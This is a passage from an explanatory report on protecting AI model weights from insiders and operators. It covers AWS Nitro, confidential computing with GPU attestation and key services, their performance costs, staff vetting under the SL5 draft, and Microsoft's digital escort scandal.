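She starts with the fixed measurements, which might include memory errors on each GPU, temperatures, and how long users wait for answers. If one host looks faulty, she drains it, meaning the fleet's software sends it no new requests and lets it finish the ones it has. Then she restarts it, which clears its memory and reloads the weights. If the fault comes back, she replaces the host with a spare and leaves the broken one for a technician. If the failing hosts all received a new release that morning, she redeploys the previous signed version.

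She can do all this without knowing what caused the fault. That suits a large fleet, where hosts are much alike and a fresh copy of known software is easier to trust than a machine repaired by hand. It also means nobody can leave behind an undocumented fix that the next release breaks.

In the original example the restarts did not help, so the developers would then try to reproduce the fault on a test machine that has debugging tools but no valuable weights, as AWS does for rare Nitro faults, using special hardware outside the live service. If they need a measurement that the hosts do not report, they have to add it to the software, get a colleague to review the change, and release it, which takes longer than typing a command. Google's safe proxies also handle most repairs without a shell, but Google keeps an emergency route as a backup.

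The people who run such a fleet depend heavily on its management interfaces, so they need those interfaces to keep working during an outage. Redford and Kuan found that operators' credentials for Nitro last long enough to remain usable if the service that issues them fails for a while, but expire soon enough to limit how long a stolen one is useful.

### NCC's review of Nitro

AWS hired NCC Group to assess seven claims about its Nitro system, and Redford and Kuan did the work in late 2022 and early 2023. AWS claimed that no employee can log in to a host and that no administrative interface can reach a customer's content there. It also claimed that employees cannot read customers' encrypted storage or encrypted network traffic, and that the administrative interfaces always require authentication and authorization and always log their use. The last claim was that hosts run only tested and signed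 software from an authorized deployment service, so no employee can put code on them directly.

The reviewers concluded that the architecture fully supported all seven claims. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, announced the result for AWS and quoted NCC's finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" them. NCC prefaced that finding with an important qualification, "As a matter of design". The reviewers interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and studied internal documents, but they did not test a server or examine the code in depth. The review excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and the physical security of the data centres, and NCC said it could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed.

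The review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed Nitro without a hidden login or an emergency bypass, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could not create one by exploiting a bug. The reviewers also gave some weight to motive, arguing that AWS employees have no reason to want customers' data and that such access would go against the company's business interests. This argument is persuasive for most customers, but a model that cost $200 million to train gives an outsider a strong reason to bribe or threaten an employee.

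### The machine-checked proof

AWS has since proved that one part of Nitro's actual code does what it should. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the hypervisor was hard to prove correct because it handled device drivers and Amazon's business rules as well as keeping virtual machines apart. AWS moved that last job into a small new program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor no longer has direct access to customers' memory and must send requests to the engine, which checks each one.

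Becker, Chong and colleagues presented the proof at a conference in 2026. It has about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step. They proved that the engine's operations behave exactly as specified, that one virtual machine's operations cannot change another's private state, and that private state remains hidden.

The proof of secrecy relies on noninterference. It compares two servers that are identical except that a virtual machine holds model A on one and model B on the other. An observer who can see everything except that virtual machine's private memory cannot tell the servers apart. The proof establishes that this remains true after any operation it covers, except for differences revealed by information that the specification deliberately allows out. If no operation reveals even which model is in memory, no sequence of operations can reveal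 its weights, whereas testing could show this only for the sequences someone tried.

Saidi notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes that both the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, work correctly. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, but Becker and colleagues had not yet extended it to the management of PCI devices. This is a significant gap for AI because GPUs usually connect to a server as PCI devices. The engine also runs only on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor, so the proof does not yet cover GPU servers with Intel or AMD processors. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

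### The people who sign the software

Neither NCC's review nor the proof removes the power of the people who write and approve the software. If they released a version with a hidden login, or with a command that sends out the weights, the servers would accept it because its signature would be valid. Redford and Kuan concluded that even a malicious Nitro developer could not get unauthorised functions past AWS's procedures for developing and approving software. The protection therefore still depends on colleagues checking one another's work, as it does with approved logins.

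Review should work better for a proposed change than for a login request. A reviewer can read the change during working hours, with no outage under way, and the change stays on record afterwards. Someone approving a login during an outage has a few minutes and no commands to read yet. However, a malicious release can reach the whole fleet, rather than the one host a malicious login reaches.

Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders check what it signs. It records every release in a public log that nobody can alter without detection, and users' devices send requests only to servers whose software appears in the log. Trail of Bits objected that Apple effectively owns the keys behind the servers' attestations, which limits what the attestations can guarantee to users. The log partly answers this objection, because Apple could still sign a malicious release but could not hide its existence.

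Researchers can also inspect the software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for downloading each release and running it on a Mac. Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who can remotely run any code they choose on the service with any permissions, and $250,000 for access to users' requests outside the protected servers. None of the published reward categories is specifically for copying Apple's weights, although Apple says it will consider any serious flaw for a reward.

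These checks would do less to prevent the theft of model weights. Apple publishes a release within 90 days of logging it, but a thief could copy a model in the first hour. Users' devices send data only to servers running listed software, which protects that data but not the weights. If Apple's staff loaded the weights onto a server running unlisted software, the server would receive no user requests but would still have the weights. To protect the weights in the same way, Apple would have to keep them encrypted and have the system that holds the key check the server's software before releasing the key.

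## The case for hardware that hides memory from operators

Confidential computing adds this check on the software without locking repair staff out of the server. Its supporters argue that staff can be allowed to keep administering a machine if the hardware stops them from reading the memory of the program that runs the model. A technician could open a shell on the host, patch its operating system and restart it without seeing the weights.

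Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. Not even the host's operating system can read its memory, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Debugging features do not work inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it is running. The barrier has to be in hardware because an administrator could get around a software barrier by loading more software. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but the paper describes this method as too immature for models of this size.

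The paper's design assumes that the attacker already controls every machine, network and storage system outside the protected area. A dishonest administrator and an outsider with a stolen password therefore face the same barrier, and nobody has to tell them apart.

### Unlocking a model step by step

Suppose a developer rents a server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. Before using it, the developer encrypts the weight files and uploads only the encrypted copy to cloud storage. The developer gives the decryption key to a key service, a program that holds keys and uses them only for requests that meet a written policy. The people who administer the storage can't read the weights.

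The host's hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine. The server's main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor cannot reach, so an administrator who copies that memory from the host gets unreadable data. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. The hypervisor then assigns the GPUs to the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's driver inside it agrees on secret session keys with each GPU.

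The virtual machine contains nothing secret yet. The next step is attestation, which proves what the machine is. The processor signs a report containing fingerprints of the software that the virtual machine started with, and changing even one byte of that software would change its fingerprint. Each GPU signs its own report with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA built into the chip during manufacture.

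*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how software checks the report from an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The software follows a chain of certificates back to NVIDIA and checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It then compares the report's measurements of firmware and settings with the values NVIDIA has published for that version, and the GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match.

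The virtual machine sends its evidence to the key service, along with a new public key that the signed report covers. If the evidence matches the policy, the key service encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key and sends it back. The host carries the reply but can't decrypt it, because the matching private key never leaves the virtual machine. An administrator can't substitute his own public key without invalidating the signature.

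The virtual machine downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its protected memory. It then re-encrypts them with the session keys and sends them to the GPUs, which decrypt them into their own protected memory. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys the temporary keys and the GPUs wipe their memory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not delay individual answers.

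### The administrator's remaining powers

The host's administrator can still stop the virtual machine, restart it, disconnect its network or give it too little processor time to work properly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explicitly excludes such denial of service from NVIDIA's protection. A saboteur could take the model offline this way. But a technician needs the same powers for ordinary repairs, and using them does not reveal the model's weights.

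The administrator can no longer read the virtual machine's memory or the protected GPU memory, or attach a debugger to the model's program from the host. The baseboard management controller, which bypasses the operating system's permissions, gets only basic information about the GPU's health. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so a technician can't install an altered version. If a technician installs an old signed version with a known flaw, the next attestation report will show it.

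Restarts become more complicated because a restarted machine has to pass attestation again before it gets the key. If the key service is down, the host comes back without a model. If a technician installs new GPU firmware that the policy does not yet allow, the key service refuses the request even though the repair was legitimate.

Rolling back a bad release, one of the Dublin engineer's main remedies, can fail for the same reason. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to withdraw key access from retired software, particularly when it has a security flaw. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, get the key legitimately and exploit the flaw to steal the weights. A developer that wants quick rollbacks should therefore keep a recent, safe version on the approved list, and update the list before technicians change any firmware.

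Like Nitro, the hardware does not stop people from logging in to the virtual machine, and the attestation report will be genuine even if the approved software includes SSH. In the earlier staffing example, confidential computing could shut out the vendor's 12 support engineers and the cloud provider's technicians, provided they work only on the host. To shut out its own 20 engineers, the developer would have to remove logins from the virtual machine, and would then face the same problems with unexpected faults as Apple and AWS, although staff could still access the host for repairs.

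### NVIDIA's protected mode

On an ordinary server, administrators can read and change a GPU's memory through a connection the operating system uses to control the device. They can do the same with its registers, the small storage locations that hold settings and status. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode blocks most of this access.

To compare an H100's normal and protected modes, Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile administrator and tried to read all 4.2 million register fields that the GPU makes available to the host. About 333,000 fields (8%) returned a nonzero value in normal mode, compared with 1,042 in protected mode. NVIDIA leaves some registers readable so that staff can manage the GPU, but it does not document what most of them contain. The researchers asked the company to explain why each one needs to stay readable.

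The mode also reserves a large part of the GPU's memory, about 90% in the example in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, as a protected region that the host cannot read. Data going in or out must pass through a shared area of main memory called a bounce buffer. The host can read this buffer, so the sender encrypts the data before putting it there and the receiver decrypts it. Each message also carries a tag that reveals tampering, and both sides count messages so that an attacker cannot record one and resend it.

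Most large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, this traffic stayed unencrypted even when eight GPUs worked in protected mode. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts it, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. A model like Kimi-K2.7-Code, which occupied sixteen GPUs in two servers, would need two such virtual machines and separate protection for the traffic between them. Jain and colleagues warn that one unprotected server or chip in such a group breaks the protection.

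Even in protected mode, the GPU keeps the weights unencrypted in its memory and relies only on access controls to protect them. NVIDIA accepts this because its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the memory directly. If the access controls have no flaws, they should be enough to stop an administrator working through software.

Gu and colleagues found leaks on the H100, although none revealed weights. NVIDIA's driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left information about the command queue readable. An administrator could use this information to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Larger transfers also took noticeably longer, so their timing revealed something about their size. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA.

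They could not reach a conclusion about transfers made by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, because outsiders cannot inspect important parts of it. This gap is significant because serving software normally uses CUDA to load the weights. They also tested only one GPU at a time, since their server did not support protected mode across several. Their work is good evidence that the barrier exists and blocks the obvious routes, but a developer still has to trust NVIDIA about much of what happens behind it.

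### Protecting the model and protecting the prompts

A service can hide users' prompts from operators while leaving the model exposed, or the reverse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting prompts and protecting the model as independent goals that need separate designs. To protect prompts, a user's device checks the server's attestation report and encrypts the prompt so that only the protected program can read it. To protect the model, the developer's key service checks the report before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

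If the cloud provider decrypts each prompt before passing it to the protected program, the model may be safe, but the provider can read the prompts. Apple's original Private Cloud Compute servers have the opposite problem. Customers therefore learn little from a claim that a service uses confidential computing unless the company explains whose secrets it protects, and from whom.

The paper also discusses restricted operator access, which limits what the cloud provider's own staff can do. A provider can leave its management programs out of customers' virtual machines and prevent its staff from connecting to those machines. But it normally keeps administrative interfaces that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, including its security policies. The paper suggests restricting these interfaces as well. It cites AWS Nitro as an example and acknowledges that outsiders have difficulty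 verifying such restrictions.

Anyone who can edit the key service's security policy can, in effect, decrypt the weights. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the policy to give himself permission to decrypt them. Protecting the inference host does not prevent this attack, because the attacker reads the model without touching a GPU.

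The developer can put the key service in one of three places, and the choice determines who might be able to bypass the check.

| Location of the key service | Main advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easy to set up, often with built-in attestation checks | The provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's account, may be able to get the weights decrypted |
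| A machine the developer controls | The provider cannot change the policy | The developer has to build the service securely, protect its network connection and limit its own administrators |
| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves that environment | The service is hard to build, and some environments have no permanent storage for the key |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but using it weakens the promise that the provider can't read the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require the key service to run inside the protected environment. Wherever the developer runs the service, it would make sense to require two people to approve any policy change. Policy changes are much rarer than repairs, so approvers would have more time to read each request.

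The paper recommends logging every use of the key and, for particularly risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. That would make theft harder, but it would suit a small, stable fleet better than one that restarts hosts at all hours. Bringing the service online would require either another on-call rotation or automation that an attacker may be able to trigger.

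The company that builds the protected program could also hide a leak in it. To guard against this, the paper suggests that the developer and the cloud provider each build the program from the same source code and check that the results match. Readable copies of the weights also exist before the developer encrypts them, usually on the systems that trained the model. The paper recommends destroying those copies after encryption or, for the most dangerous models, training inside a protected environment from the start.

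### The cost in speed

NVIDIA published measurements in 2026 and claimed that protected servers reach up to 98% of normal performance. It ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on an HGX B300 server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel's TDX, with protection on and off and everything else the same. The tests covered 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, protected mode reduced tokens per second by 2.0% to 7.5%. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it reduced them by 1.0% to 3.6%. Only two of the fourteen combinations reached 98% of normal speed. The average loss was about 4%, which is more than the headline implies but still small.

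Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies that report a much larger slowdown, with latency (the time users wait) increasing by 10 to 20%. They give this as one reason most AI services run without confidential computing. The difference between measuring latency and measuring tokens per second does not explain the gap, because NVIDIA's figures for the time between tokens, which is also a measure of latency, changed by at most about 8%.

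More of the slowdown comes from software. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that the GPU's own calculations run at practically full speed in protected mode, but the popular serving program vLLM lost about 26% of its performance on a B300. The delay came from the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU. Serving programs normally move data while the GPU is calculating, but in protected mode these transfers have to wait for one another. vLLM lost only about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000, because its calculations take longer and waiting is a smaller share of the total time.

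NVIDIA had adapted its serving software to reduce this waiting, for example by moving some of the copying to a separate process. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a similar contrast on the B200, with losses of 1 to 3% for well-configured software and 30 to 40% for standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so both companies have a commercial interest in low figures. But *The Serialized Bridge* also reports that software changes recovered performance, which makes the low figures more believable.

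A larger loss raises the cost of a fleet because the same work requires more servers. A service that needs 1,000 servers without protection would need about 1,040 at NVIDIA's average loss and about 1,350 at a loss of 26%. A loss of 10 to 20% is plausible for a company that switches on protected mode and changes nothing else, but it is an outdated estimate of what current hardware can achieve.

The performance penalty also depends on the workload. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested a small Llama model on NVIDIA's H200 and found that the penalty shrank as prompts grew longer and the server processed more requests together. NVIDIA also measured a smaller penalty with long prompts, but with short prompts it found a larger penalty at 128 simultaneous requests than at four.

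NVIDIA's published percentages don't cover start-up, when the whole model has to cross the encrypted connection. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes an earlier study in which swapping models took longer in protected mode. On-call engineers would notice a slower start-up more than a small loss of speed, because they rely on restarts to fix many faults.

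Other chip makers now offer similar protection. Google announced the TPU 8tx, a version of its own AI chip with confidential computing, in November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* that the system protects data and model weights in memory, with almost no loss of speed according to Google.

### Apple's servers in Google's data centres

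In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud to run its most demanding AI features on NVIDIA GPUs. Google, rather than Apple, owns these servers and the data centres that house them. The servers combine the protected mode of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip.

Apple uses confidential computing but says it does not rely on this hardware alone to stop attacks by someone with privileged access to the host. An administrator there might, for instance, learn secrets from the timing of a protected program's work. Apple therefore bans privileged access to the host's software as well as to the virtual machine. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić,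 said at a conference that attestation covers both the host and the virtual machine, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026).

Attestation depends on a root of trust, a chip or key that the rest of the system relies on without verifying. Anyone who stole the signing key behind it could forge reports for a server running any software. For every component that could leak users' data if compromised, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This works like two-party authorization, since a forger would have to defeat each vendor's root of trust.

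Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet. As with its log of software releases, nobody can alter old entries without being detected. Apple says it aims to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a component before it reaches the data centre. InfoQ (2026) sees the ledger as a sign of how little Apple trusts the infrastructure it rents, because Apple tracks the components itself instead of relying on Google's attestation.

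Some of the other precautions are there in case an attacker gets into the protected software anyway. A separate process reads incoming network data first, and the software that handles many users' requests restarts often, which limits how long an intruder could stay in it. The attestation keys stay in their own confidential virtual machine, cut off from outside input.

Apple did not have all of these protections in place at launch and said it would phase them in during a preview over the summer. Its guarantees still concern users' data. The same hardware could also keep a model's weights from Google's administrators, but only if Google had no control over the service that releases the key.

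## The case for fewer, vetted and escorted staff

No matter how well the hardware hides a server's memory, someone has to write the key service's policy, sign the software and replace failed GPUs. Defence and intelligence agencies have dealt with this problem for decades. They accept that some people will always be able to touch the machines, so they control who those people are, how many there are, and who watches them.

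In the earlier staffing example, each of 32 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal the model. Cutting the group to 20 lowers the chance that it contains a willing thief from about 3% to 2%. If a theft takes two people, the same cut reduces the number of possible pairs from 496 to 190, so the risk falls by more than 60%. If vetting then halves each person's chance of being willing to steal, the risk from a lone thief halves and the risk from a pair falls to a quarter. A company with a two-person rule therefore gains more from a small, vetted team than a company without one.

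However, the members of a small team know one another well, which makes it easier for one to recruit another, and a foreign intelligence service has fewer people to identify.

### Custodians and escorts in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues have written detailed staff rules of this kind for AI companies. Their draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI developers, government and data-centre firms. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach RAND's highest security level within six months of deciding to do so. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, even the best current practice at leading AI companies falls short of that security level.

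Under the draft, a company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers custodians, the few people trusted with the model weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the background questionnaire for US government security clearances. Further requirements increase with the level.

| Level | Background checks | Conditions added at this level |
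|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, interviews with the person and with referees | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Disclosure form, interviews with the person and with referees | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

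Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Someone can run up debts or fall out with an employer faster than that, so monitoring between screenings probably matters more. This monitoring ranges from occasional criminal-record checks to closely watching what custodians do on the protected systems. NIST's notes, which the draft reproduces, cite evidence that before committing a crime, some insiders show signs of trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues. NIST also warns that using personnel records to look for such signs raises privacy concerns.

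The protected machines are in sealed rooms, which the draft calls Red Zones, behind double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Custodians may enter without an escort, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and the hardware vendor's engineers, must have a custodian with them throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do.

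These rules take a lot of staff time. Keeping two custodians on site around the clock requires 336 hours of work a week, or nine full-time people, not counting cover for holidays. That is nearly half of RAND's SL3 limit of 20.

The draft's ban on interactive coding limits custodians too. Even a custodian standing next to the server can't write a script there and run it on the weights. A criminal who threatened a custodian could therefore make them do only what the approved tools allow or what they could do to the hardware by hand. The draft also caps how much data can leave, in case the staff rules fail.

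A company that serves models to the public could copy the draft's staff rules but not its whole design. The draft describes a network with no outside connections, for training models and using them inside the company, but an ordinary inference host has to answer requests from the internet.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop the attackers they have in mind. They call private vetting "inherently limited", since a company can use only legally available sources, and they suggest that AI developers may need classified contracts, government information or new laws. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equal standard. Another open question is whether companies can monitor staff this closely in states with strict privacy laws, such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

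### The NSA after Snowden

Government vetting can fail too. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied the documents he gave to journalists in 2013. He was a contractor for the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and had been one of its system administrators. A rule about nationality or location would not have excluded him, because he was an American citizen working in Hawaii.

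Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, responded with two measures that did not depend on judging anyone's character. In June 2013 he told Congress that the agency was introducing a two-person rule for system administrators. In August he said the agency planned to cut its roughly 1,000 administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work.

If each person has the same invented one-in-a-thousand chance as before of being willing to steal, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 100 has a chance of just under 10%. But each of the remaining 100 might control more machines, and whoever writes the automation gains power over all the machines.

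Announcing such a cut is much easier than making it. In a 2016 audit, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had neither effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access nor fully deployed the technology for monitoring them. If an agency with that much reason to act struggled for three years, an AI company still adding servers every month should expect the same difficulty.

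### RAND's secure inference data centres

Staff numbers are easier to keep low if the building needs little attention. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for facilities that only run trained models and are meant to reach SL5. In 2024, RAND thought that level was out of reach. It now says companies could build these centres with proven technology, though it recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

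The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. People outside the building can't send commands in through a diode that carries error reports out. Prompts and answers still have to travel in opposite directions, so the design also relies on formally verified protocols, meaning that engineers prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between parts work as intended. The builders leave out every feature the centre does not need, which also leaves fewer things to break.

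RAND admits that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An AI company that updates its serving software every week would find it very hard to leave that software unchanged, because the updates include bug fixes.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe the trade-offs behind a similar but stricter design. Comer works at RAND, and Young is a consultant. They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, removed every process and feature they could, and only then decided how each remaining part should behave. Their design has fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what people can bring in, and as few people on site as possible. They accepted that the service would be "delay-tolerant" and "intermittent".

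That last choice explains how so few people could run the facility. If a service may stop for a day, its operator can wait until morning for two vetted engineers to arrive. An operator that promises 99.99% availability for a public service can't wait that long, so it needs either staff nearby at all hours or enough spare servers to run without the broken ones. Comer and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If they are right, AI companies will benefit less from SL5's staff rules in their existing buildings than in new ones.

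### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, revealed that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. Those systems held some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. The department required anyone handling this data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Microsoft met the requirement by having cleared Americans, called digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands.

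An engineer in China would file a ticket, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs to find a fault, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system.

In principle, escorting is stricter than the approved login in the night-time example, because an escort can see every command before it runs, whereas the approver in Dublin agreed to an hour of commands she had not seen. But the escorts often had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Insight Global, a staffing company with about 50 escorts, advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were listed only as desirable. One escort told ProPublica that they had to trust the engineers because "we really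 can't tell" whether a command is harmful.

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said an escort would have no way of knowing if a script called "fix_servers.sh" secretly did something harmful. He argued that escorting still produced a recording and a witness, and that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Escorting is a fair defence against carelessness, since an escort can notice a password or a customer's file on the screen, but a poor one against theft, because a recording helps only after the data has been taken.

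Microsoft chose escorts largely because of cost. Indy Crowley, the manager who negotiated with the government, said defence officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He considered this too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance". NIST already recommended that anyone escorting uncleared or foreign maintenance staff be technically qualified as well as cleared. It had written that advice for visits to restricted offices, where an escort may only have to keep a visitor away from the wrong screen, but an escort who types a stranger's commands has a much harder job.

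Several people warned Microsoft about the risk, including one of its own cybersecurity leaders. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. The inspector general of the department's IT agency closed the case that August and referred it to the agency's managers.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems", that escorts received specific training, and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests through Lockbox, its internal approval tool. The global staff did lack direct access, but this gave little protection because a harmful command does the same damage whoever pastes it. Audit logs and automatic code checks offered more protection. ProPublica reported no attack through the escort system, but said it was difficult to know whether one had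 happened.

### The Pentagon's response

Three days after the first report, Microsoft announced that no China-based engineering teams would support the Defense Department's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems.

In August, ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had given the department that February. Under the plan, screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel", but it didn't mention that some of those personnel were foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts might be a staffing company's contractors. Officials had accepted the plan. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, blamed a failure to ask the vendor exactly the right question. An AI developer that rents servers could easily make the same mistake, so it should ask its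 provider which countries the support engineers work from, who employs the escorts, and what the escorts know about the software.

Hegseth's office said in August that it had completed a review of foreign staff at technology contractors. ProPublica reported that later that month he sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, opened a separate investigation into whether its China-based engineers had compromised national security, and ordered an outside audit. By then ProPublica had also found China-based staff maintaining systems for the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and Microsoft suggested it would end that practice too.

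The department kept escorts. Its new rules, which ProPublica described in September, allow only staff from "non-adversarial countries" and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to. Cloud providers must also log who the escort and the engineer were, the engineer's country of origin, and the commands they ran. These changes address the weakness that the escorts had described. An escort who understands the system might well question "fix_servers.sh" and open the file before running it.

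In December 2025 Congress put the ban into law. According to ProPublica, the measure covers direct and indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also requires the defense secretary to brief congressional committees on how well the controls work and on any security incidents, first by June 1, 2026, and then every year for three years. The Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions at the end of 2025 about the progress of the investigation and the audit. By mid-2026, ProPublica's index of the series, *Zero Trust Archives*, listed no later article on the outcome of either.

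### Nationality, location and the night shift

Summaries of the new law disagree about whom it excludes. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically in certain countries. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on those countries' citizens, even when an American supervises them. A location rule would exclude an American working in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen working in Seattle, and a citizenship rule would do the reverse.

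A location rule has a clearer security purpose than a citizenship rule. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. An engineer who works outside China is beyond the immediate reach of the police there, though the engineer's family may not be. A citizenship rule would address pressure through family, but it would also exclude many honest engineers from a field that is already short of engineers.

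Either rule can break up a follow-the-sun rotation. The law applies only to the Defense Department's cloud, and under any of these descriptions it would not bar an engineer in Dublin. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025) had proposed a broader ban on anyone who was not a citizen of the United States or of an ally. Ireland is militarily neutral, so whether that ban covered the Dublin team would have depended on how the law defined an ally.

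Suppose an AI developer went further and kept all access inside the United States. New York and Honolulu are only five or six hours apart, so two American offices cannot cover the whole day without someone working at night. The developer would probably use a single site. In the earlier staffing example, this replaces 12 reliability engineers in two countries with eight in one. With the eight developers included and the vendor's staff admitted only under escort, 16 people would hold access, which is below RAND's limit of 20. The location rule reduces the number of people with access, but those who remain have to work the night shifts that Google's rotation was designed to avoid. They will make more mistakes because they are tired, and some will leave.

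Replacing vetted staff takes time. A government clearance can take many months, and a private company that imitates the process should not expect to be much quicker. If a quarter of a 16-person team leaves each year and vetting takes six months, an average of two posts will be empty at any time. Thiergart and colleagues would let newcomers work provisionally during vetting, with extra controls. If those controls include an escort, each new hire will take up an experienced engineer's time for months.

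Qualified escorts are expensive because an engineer who can judge every command could often do the repair alone, so the company pays two experts for one job. The extra cost is easiest to justify when the visitor knows something the staff don't, as a vendor's GPU specialist does. But the escort is then least able to judge the work, particularly if the vendor's diagnostic program is closed and outsiders can understand little of its output.

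The company can often remove model weights from a host before a visitor works on it. This leaves the visitor much less to learn than on a defence network, where the layout itself is sensitive and an engineer can learn a good deal of it by watching a screen. If staff take the faulty host out of service, clear it and cut it off from the stored weights before the vendor's engineer arrives, the escort no longer has to recognise an attempt to copy the model. The escort still has to watch for tampering, and staff should check the host's firmware before they load the weights again.

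## The case for limiting how much data can leave

A dishonest engineer might pass the vetting, get a login approved and work beside an escort who doesn't understand the commands. He could then read the weights, but he would still have to get them out of the building. A large model takes up about a terabyte, while an engineer repairing a server mainly sends out text, such as error messages and command output. If the company caps outgoing traffic at little more than its normal level, even a thief with full control of a server will need a long time to send the model out, and someone may notice the extra traffic.

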